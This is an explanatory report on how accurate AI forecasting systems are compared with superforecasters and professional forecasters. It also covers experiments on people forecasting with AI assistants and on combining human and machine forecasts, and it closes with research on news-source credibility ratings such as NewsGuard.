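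Parity with superforecasters seems to have come a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that Cassi's system had since ranked above them on market questions too. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

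These figures do not show a difference, but one may still exist. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

### The frozen human baseline

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, published an objection, *Not So Fast*, which points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They usually revise as news arrives and discuss questions in teams, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The company also complains that many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, reward looking up data rather than judgement.

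The company has a stake in the answer, but its point about teams is sound. Other features of the comparison favour the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* noted that it compares one AI system with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Cassi's system is itself a small crowd, so the humans' advantage is smaller against Cassi than against a single model.

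Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which several superforecasters warned that an AI system will eventually pass the human score by luck, because developers enter new ones every two weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but apparently had not published any results by early December. A new round would remove the two-year gap, but it would not satisfy Good Judgment if the superforecasters again answered alone and only once.

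### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants a market price for each market question, so an entrant could do fairly well by copying that price. Good Judgment cites one model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, tested 527 entrants against the market price. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the price by 0.022 and 0.017. Either lead would be significant if it were the only one tested, and Dominus argues that it is fair to treat them this way because other people had singled out both in advance. The 0.005 difference between the two is far smaller than the uncertainty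 in either score.

The significance test compares entrants with the market price on the day of the deadline, although the analysis describes it as a test against the price they saw, which was from ten days earlier. The deadline price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so an entrant that copied the price it saw would count as worse than the market. On the published rankings, 69 of 273 entries did better than the earlier price. Dominus does not report how many of those leads are too large to be luck.

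Knowing the market price certainly helps. ForecastBench runs its own test models on the same questions with and without the price, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the comparison doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without a price. The superforecasters also had prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

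Dominus credits the institute with disclosing that seeing a price is an advantage and with publishing a separate ranking without that advantage. The institute told Dominus that the deadline price is the right standard for the leading systems because they have tools and scaffolds.

An official with access to an active market therefore gains little from most of these systems. She needs them most when no market exists, and results on the market questions cannot show how accurate they would be then. The dataset questions are better evidence because the systems have no market price to copy, but these questions cover regular, well-recorded quantities, which computers forecast best.

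*Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster matched the market but did not beat it. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, putting the chance of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. However, a more confident forecast always scores better when the expected event happens. The test is also small, because the US central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year.

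Some developers do make money from their forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can bet only on the questions where the price looks most wrong, while ForecastBench averages over all its questions. This gain also attracted attention because it was extreme.

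### Same questions, same season

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as AI systems during the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series of scores for a team of the best bots against a team of Pros. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

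| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus uses a form of the logarithmic score. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of a per cent lower. The summer gap is tiny, but the published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six score points either way, so either team could still be somewhat better.

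In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot when ranked individually. The bots also varied greatly in quality, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A buyer who chose a system without checking its record could easily get a much weaker forecaster than the headline result suggests.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that ordinary AI models with a standard prompt would overtake its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. Other systems have already overtaken them with the help of scaffolds.

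In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times, and other AIs came second and fifth. The win is weaker evidence than the team comparison, because a cup has only about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup but was about 40th partway through the summer one. At that point, by Astral Codex Ten's count, only two of the ten leading humans and two of the ten leading AIs had kept a top-ten place.

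### Forecasts about AI itself

AI forecasters have therefore roughly caught up with the best humans on ordinary questions, but both may be bad at forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Superforecasters' predictions about ForecastBench fit this pattern. In a survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat their score by 2028, but the best systems had matched it five months later.

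The misses may all come from one mistake, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will be wrong about mathematics, programming and forecasting together. In that case, future forecasts may be fine. Alternatively, the usual method of starting from history and adjusting slightly may not suit a technology that changes this fast. Asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to fix the problem. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the AI then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

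Officials also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious incident would be if a testing law passed. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them, about a year before Alexander wrote. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead officials about a law's effect, because governments may tend to pass testing laws after AI has become dangerous. Incidents would then be more common where such laws exist, even if the laws reduce them. The institute's researchers are using a strategy game to separate cause from correlation, because they can replay it from a saved position with one thing changed.

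### Predicting the results of research

Two studies tested whether AI can predict the results of experiments, which is closer to what an official wants to know.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues gave five leading LLMs small machine-learning programs, each with its current score and a proposed change meant to improve or worsen the program. The LLMs predicted the new scores. The researchers then ran the experiments and analysed 269 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. The worst, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only 13% of the variation.

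Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a result was two standard deviations above zero, the best model had typically predicted about 1.2. This doesn't show that the models were too cautious, because a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do best should predict modest changes for all of them. The published figures imply that when the best model predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. Large jumps will still surprise anyone who relies on these predictions, and a few of them could matter more for the pace of AI progress than many small gains.

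Results in economics are more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave LLMs the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and had them predict the effects without searching the web. The main sample has 1,459 predictions from 36 papers whose results first appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, which had the latest training data, could be tested on 21 of the papers. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

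These were causal forecasts, because a randomised trial measures a programme's effects. AI can therefore make useful causal forecasts on subjects that researchers have studied many times. The study had no human forecasters for comparison. AI regulation also has no similar set of past trials for an LLM to learn from.

### Rare and distant events

Anyone can now use an AI tool to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and the director of product at Metaculus used its new Autocast tool to forecast whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. AI forecasters' record on ordinary questions gives little reason to trust such an estimate.

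Part of the difficulty is that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes. AI forecasters are good at finding recent news, which helps a great deal in predicting an event next month but very little in predicting one in 2100.

The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts for rare events, because large relative errors in small probabilities barely change it. If an AI system gave a 1% chance to every event whose true chance was 0.1%, its expected score would worsen by only 0.00008. The margin of error on Cassi's market score is about 200 times larger. A system could therefore overstate the probability of every rare danger tenfold, or greatly understate it, and still rank first.

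Alexander asked AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated the probability at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. He did not change his mind, because he thought the question was too unlike the ones the systems had proved accurate on. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just criticised people who would refuse to trust AI forecasters. His reason is still a good one, though a person could use it to dismiss any unwelcome forecast.

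Asking more systems would not help much. On a question without a base rate or a market price, a search mostly finds other people's opinions, including published surveys of experts. Several systems could agree on 3% because they had all read the same survey.

A better test, which Astral Codex Ten calls the dream experiment, would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and have it forecast them. Researchers could then check forecasts made decades ahead without waiting decades. They would still have few catastrophes to score forecasts against, and none resembling a loss of control over AI.

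## Giving human forecasters an AI assistant

An official with an AI forecaster as accurate as a superforecaster could copy its forecast. Few ministries would accept that, because someone has to be accountable for the advice, and she may know things that the AI does not. She is more likely to consult the AI and then make her own forecast, which could be more accurate than one she made alone but still less accurate than the AI's.

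### An experiment with good and bad assistants

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and asked them six forecasting questions about the end of December. The analysis covered 991 people, excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored their assistant. Each participant received $5, and three people drawn at random from the most accurate tenth won $100.

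The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three LLMs to chat with:

- a careful assistant, which was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to act like a superforecaster, start from base rates and give a range
- an overconfident assistant, which was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be too sure of itself
- a control assistant, which was an older and much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to make forecasts at all

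The forecasters gave quantities as answers, so the Brier score, which scores probabilities, did not apply. The researchers instead measured how far each answer was from the truth and divided that distance by the control group's standard deviation, which makes errors comparable across questions. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Control | Careful | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
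| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in one day | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in one month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The careful assistant lowered the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers followed their preregistered plan for these comparisons, except that they trimmed extreme answers from all three groups instead of only the control group. Otherwise, a few absurd numbers would have dominated the averages.

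The Bitcoin question distorts the comparison between the two assistants. It asked for the network's computing power in a unit that gives an enormous number, and many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer from people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than from people with the careful one, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant lowered the average error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference.

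Leaving the question out is reasonable, since mixing up two quantities is not a forecasting error. But Schoenegger and colleagues excluded it after seeing the results, and they want the experiment repeated before anyone relies on the ranking. Even among the other five questions, people with the overconfident assistant did better on two. Six questions are too few to establish which assistant is better.

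### Why a bad adviser helped

When the researchers asked both assistants for their own forecasts, the overconfident one was further from the truth on all six questions. Its forecasts were nearly six times too high for Mediterranean crossings and more than four times too high for AI papers. Yet people who used it made smaller errors than the control group on every question except the exchange rate.

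Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped. Discussing numbers and uncertainty with an LLM may prompt people to think harder, even if the LLM's own estimates are poor.

A simpler explanation is that the assistants gave people a rough sense of scale. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The overconfident assistant's forecast was 46% too high, which is much closer. The raw data fit this explanation, because before trimming, the group averages on some questions differed by up to a factor of a thousand. If it is right, an official who already knows the rough scale would gain less. The researchers found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants, but they measured skill with only three short questions.

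The control assistant may also have made people's forecasts worse. No group worked without an LLM, so the gains of 24% and 28% are relative to a weak assistant that refused to forecast. The researchers chose this control so that every group would spend time engaging with the questions, and they think LLM assistance is unlikely to do harm overall. A follow-up could settle this by adding two groups, one that works alone and one that gets only a sheet of recent figures.

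An assistant can also improve individuals' forecasts while making the group's combined forecast worse. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.11 in the group with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 in the group with the overconfident assistant. Taking the median reduces the effect of wild guesses but doesn't correct a shared bias, and all six of the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were too high. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the overconfident assistant had the most accurate median, so this result is also tentative.

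The models are now old. GPT-4-Turbo had no information from after April 2023 and could not search the web, while current AI forecasters use the latest news and match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people use advice than about how much today's AI advice would help them.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

Suppose an official and an AI each forecast two events. The first happens and the second does not.

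| | First event | Second event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |
| AI | 50% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |

The average beats both because each forecaster is good where the other is poor. If the AI had also said 90% and 50%, averaging would have changed nothing. If it had said 95% and 5%, it would have scored 0.0025 alone, and averaging with the official's forecasts would have worsened that to 0.041.

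The rule behind these numbers is:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × mean squared gap between the forecasts

In the table, the two forecasts are always 40 points apart, so their average scores 0.13 − ¼ × 0.16 = 0.09. The average beats the better forecaster only if the mean squared gap between the forecasts is more than twice the difference between the two Brier scores. If the official scores 0.20 and the AI 0.10, their forecasts would typically have to be at least 45 points apart. Giving the official's forecast a weight of one fifth instead of one half lowers this to about 35 points, which is still a large gap.

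The official can also improve on the AI by overruling it only when she has a good reason. If a minister has told her in confidence that he will resign next week, she should ignore a forecast based on the newspapers. This can work even if she is usually less accurate than the AI, but she has to recognise which cases are exceptions.

### How well people use AI advice

People are often bad at recognising the exceptions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

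The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

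Two of the three tasks in one experiment illustrate this. The procedure was the same for every task, and the AI alone was always right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds from photographs on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved alone.

Part of the average loss may be an artefact, because when two scores are close, the better one is partly better by luck, which makes it a slightly unfair standard for the combination. That can't explain a loss as large as 0.54, and the overall pattern also appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI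 alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

The tasks in both reviews range far beyond forecasting, so the exact figures don't carry over to an official's predictions, though the reason for the losses may well. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied what people did when an AI disagreed with them, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer. Because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, this caused more errors than it prevented.

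Practice with feedback may help people work with an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and reports somewhat better results in studies where participants learned whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences among the studies could explain them. If feedback does help, an official could learn when to trust an AI on questions that resolve within months, but she would get no such feedback on questions about catastrophe.

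### Systems that do the combining

An organisation can collect human and machine forecasts separately and combine them by rule, rather than rely on people to weigh advice. IARPA, the agency behind the earlier tournaments, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to develop such systems. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-month randomised trial of one entry, SAGE, with 1,085 people and 398 questions.

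SAGE predated LLM assistants. About 45% of the questions concerned a regularly recorded quantity, such as an exchange rate. For these, SAGE found the past data and used standard statistical models to forecast future values. Some users saw these machine forecasts, some could also adjust the models, and others saw only the past data. SAGE then pooled the human and machine forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to forecasts made closer in time to the outcome, and corrected for overconfidence.

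The combined system was more accurate than a comparison group with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they saw machine forecasts than when they saw only the past data. Benjamin and colleagues emphasise that such a system can cover more questions with the same number of people. But the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues show that beating unaided people is the easier test.

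Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, applied the harder test to a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. A person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. When people are right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and all their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability:

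hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

If people and the machine are each right 70% of the time, the rule is right 78% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 87% of the time, and the organisation would do better to follow the machine alone.

The researchers tested the rule on six existing datasets, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. In all six, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the machine alone, even where the machine was only slightly better than the people. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote. People and machines tended to be wrong about the same cases, which left the second person with fewer mistakes to correct.

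In the ten datasets on advice, the rule beat people who saw the AI's answer first by about 4.5 percentage points. Berger and colleagues included only one forecasting task in that comparison, predicting whether people would be arrested again. Still, an official who wants to keep human judgement in the process should probably write down her own forecast before looking at the AI's.

### Whether AI errors spread to human forecasters

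If many forecasters consult the same few LLMs, their errors may become more alike, and pooling their forecasts would then help less. Consulting several LLMs may not prevent this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 old Metaculus questions and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)). All three tended to overestimate how likely events were.

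Some of this correlation would arise no matter how different the models were, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. In the earlier game, someone forecasts whether two coin tosses will both be heads. If one forecaster sees only the first toss and another sees only the second, neither is biased and they share no evidence, yet the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The models' correlation of 0.77 still suggests shared mistakes, but less strongly than it first appears to. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, which comes from earlier research on other questions.

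Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. For 179 Metaculus questions open before and after the launch, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November with its first from February 2023 onwards. If the community had begun to rely on LLMs, its forecasts should have moved towards the LLMs' answers.

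It did move slightly in that direction, but people and LLMs could both have been moving towards the truth. Spiro therefore estimated:

change in community forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (LLM forecast − old forecast)

The value of c measures how far the community's forecast moved towards the LLMs' forecast, beyond any movement towards the truth. It was 0.023, or about a quarter of a point for every ten points between the community's old forecast and the LLMs'. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which includes zero.

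This null result is weak evidence that AI errors don't spread. With 179 questions, Spiro had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and would need about 500 questions for a reasonable test. The LLM forecasts also came from models from 2024 and 2025, not the version of ChatGPT that people could consult in early 2023. Those models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to an LLM, because their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions, while the best of the three LLMs scored 0.161 (lower is better).

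Spiro calls for a randomised experiment in which some people forecast with AI assistance and others without, because much besides ChatGPT changed in the winter it was released. The experiment should measure both whether people's errors become smaller and whether they become more alike. The group medians in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment are a reason to measure both, since an assistant may improve each person's forecast but make the combined forecast worse.

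### Where the AI is already as good as the best people

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot that included a more recent model. Ming put 78 students and other adults from Berkeley into teams of three to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams worked without AI, and the others had one of four LLMs, the newest being Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Everyone entered an individual forecast. Ming then sorted the 42 people who had an LLM by how they had used it.

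| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the LLM's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the LLM to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the LLM | 9 | 0.038 |
| LLMs alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI assistance averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without it and far worse than the LLMs alone. Those who used the LLM to check a guess would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Only the nine who reasoned with the LLM beat it, and they nearly matched the market price. These nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

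Nine people are too few to base a training course on. Ming sorted participants after the fact, and curious people might forecast well however they used an LLM. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and points to an error in the data. The people and the LLMs may also have forecast at different times, which matters when news arrives daily. Ming presents the study as preliminary and is preparing a larger one.

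Researchers have not yet shown that human input reliably adds accuracy when AI forecasts as well as the best people. It should be able to, because averaging helps most when forecasters are equally accurate. If two unbiased forecasters have the same Brier score B and their errors have correlation r, the average of their forecasts has a score of B × (1 + r) / 2. Suppose a superforecaster panel and an AI system both score 0.08. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would score 0.06. With a correlation of 0.9, it would score 0.076, an improvement that may not justify the cost of the panel.

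Good Judgment has consistently argued for combining superforecasters with AI, and a test would be easy to run. Metaculus could average the forecasts of its professional and bot teams and score the result, which would show whether the professionals add anything to the bots' forecasts, but not whether they would do better still by talking to the AI. ForecastBench's human forecasts from 2024 are not suitable for this test.

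Any benefit may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where people were much stronger than computers until about 1994, could usefully add to computers' play for roughly ten years, and then fell far behind. Forecasting differs from chess in that people sometimes have information that no computer can look up, such as what a minister intends to do.

Averaging helps least with errors that people and AI share, and both have underestimated AI progress. Only one of the six questions in the 2023 experiment concerned AI, and on that question the careful assistant's forecast was 55% too low. People who used the assistant still made smaller errors than the control group. But averaging can't correct a forecast that people and AI agree on, such as the 5% that both gave for the Millennium Problems.

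## Ratings of news sources

People who see a claim about AI on their phones may spend only a few seconds deciding whether to believe it. A source rating gives them a quick way to decide by scoring the reliability of the publisher rather than the claim.

NewsGuard produces some of the most widely studied ratings. Steven Brill, who founded Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, started the company in 2018. Readers can subscribe for $4.95 a month, but much of NewsGuard's business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for trustworthy information, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026).

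### How a publisher gets its score

A NewsGuard analyst trained in journalism checks each site against nine criteria. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. The table applies the weights from NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* to two imaginary sites: a tabloid that regularly publishes serious falsehoods, and a newsletter about AI by a careful author who uses a pseudonym.

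| Criterion | Points | Tabloid | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false content | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
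| Says who is in charge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names its writers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Score** | **100** | **60** | **57.5** |

Publishing falsehoods makes the tabloid fail both of the first two criteria, but it still scores 60, which NewsGuard describes as "credible with exceptions". The newsletter has published nothing false, but its score is one that NewsGuard calls unreliable. It loses points for hiding who owns, runs and writes it, for mixing news with opinion, and for publishing no corrections in the past year, which can count against a site even if it had nothing to correct. If the author presented it as an opinion site, it would score 70.

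A real tabloid of this kind would probably also have deceptive headlines, which would lower its score to 50. But the example shows that the score mixes accuracy with openness about who is responsible. Openness is useful evidence when a reader can't check accuracy, though an open publisher can still be wrong.

If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment and includes any reply in a written explanation called a Nutrition Label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the label before publication. A publisher that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website and links to from the label. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after talking to its analysts. This is the company's own count, but it suggests that ratings can change publishers' practices as well as readers'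 beliefs.

NewsGuard's browser extension shows an icon beside links in search results and social media feeds, which readers can click to read the label. The icon used to be green for scores of 60 or more and red for lower ones, but it now shows the score itself, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*. This is more informative because failing one criterion could turn a site from green to red.

### A test on ordinary browsing

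Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the coloured icons while people browsed the web as usual. In the summer of 2020 they offered a randomly chosen group of American adults an incentive to install the extension, and compared them with a group that received no offer. Of the 3,337 people who completed both surveys, 968 also shared records of the sites they visited. The ratings were active for three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for them on 1 July.

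The researchers detected no average change in the sites people visited, and every estimated effect was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. Participants also judged six false and four true statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The ratings changed belief in both the true and the false statements by less than 0.03 standard deviations, so they neither improved discernment nor made people more sceptical in general. The experiment was large enough to detect effects of about 0.07 standard deviations on beliefs and 0.09 on browsing.

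Most participants had little to gain from the ratings. More than 65% had visited no unreliable news site in the two to three weeks before the experiment, and the news that participants read had an average score of 87.6. They also had few chances to see the icons in search results, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* attributes visits to unreliable sites from search engines mainly to searches for a particular site, so these users may have already decided to visit before they see a warning beside the link.

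The ratings may have helped the 10% of participants whose news came from the lowest-rated sites. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the ratings were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. In its press release, NewsGuard (2022) presented this as proof that its ratings help the people who need them most.

That is too strong, because Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the "worst" tenth of the 968 participants was only about 97 people, divided between the two groups. The larger effect after the ratings disappeared could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid, but it could also be chance. Only 1.5% of participants had an average score below 60, so most of the "worst" tenth had an average that NewsGuard would count as reliable. A convincing test would need several hundred people who often visit unreliable sites.

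### Designs that are harder to miss

Ratings seem to have more effect when people see them next to every item. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* used a simulated social media feed and found that participants were better at telling true content from false when they had information about the credibility of sources. Researchers decide how much false content people see in such a simulation, and it may be far more than they would normally see.

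*NudgeCred* (Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues, 2021) describes a browser extension that changes how news posts look on Twitter (now X). It fades posts from outside the mainstream media and highlights mainstream posts in yellow if people have questioned them in the replies, or in green if nobody has. In a controlled experiment with 430 Americans, people who saw this design rated the faded and yellow posts as less credible, and the green posts as more credible, than people who saw no highlighting did. Their political ideology and distrust of the media made no detectable difference.

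People evidently followed the colours, but that improves their judgement only if the colours are right. They could be wrong if a true story attracts sceptical replies or a mainstream outlet's mistake goes unquestioned for hours. Readers may also misunderstand a label. In a two-week pilot with 52 people, those who saw yellow highlighting rated the posts as slightly more credible than the comparison group did (0.71 against 0.67). The designers had intended the opposite, and revised the design before the main experiment. They then tried it on the real feeds of 12 people for five days, which was useful for collecting suggestions but too small to measure any effect on beliefs.

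### How far raters agree

Following a rating helps readers only if the rating is accurate. No perfect list of reliable publishers exists to check ratings against, so researchers compare raters with each other.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's, covering 11,520 sites in total. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. So the experts broadly agree on which sites are better, but they disagree sharply about some. For example, the left-wing site Common Dreams received 75 out of 100 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 60 from Ad Fontes Media and 3 from a group of professional fact-checkers.

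A cut-off that suits one rating scheme may not suit another. NewsGuard counts sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. With the same cut-off, 29% of the sites on Ad Fontes Media's list and 80% of those on the fact-checkers' list would count as unreliable, partly because the two lists contain different sites.

Ordinary people can produce similar ratings more cheaply. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation*, asked two samples of about 1,000 people how much they trusted 60 sources: mainstream outlets, strongly partisan sites and sites that publish invented news. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

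Nieman Lab notes that this correlation comes largely from low ratings for the partisan and invented sites, and that the crowd and the eight fact-checkers disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Suppose both groups rate the same third of the sites at around 60 and the rest at around 20, with ratings in each set varying at random by a typical 6 points. The groups would have no shared view about which mainstream outlet is best, yet the overall correlation would still be about 0.9. A crowd's ratings can therefore help a platform demote the worst sites, but they are a poor guide to which sites are best.

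The crowd's ratings became much worse when Pennycook and Rand left out people who were unfamiliar with a source. That is a problem for the approach Facebook announced in 2018, which, according to MIT News, would have asked only readers who knew the source. The ratings probably worsened because people distrust sources they don't recognise. That distrust is usually right when a site invents news, and the people who know such a site are often its fans. But the same distrust would lead people to give a low rating to a new publication that is careful but little known.

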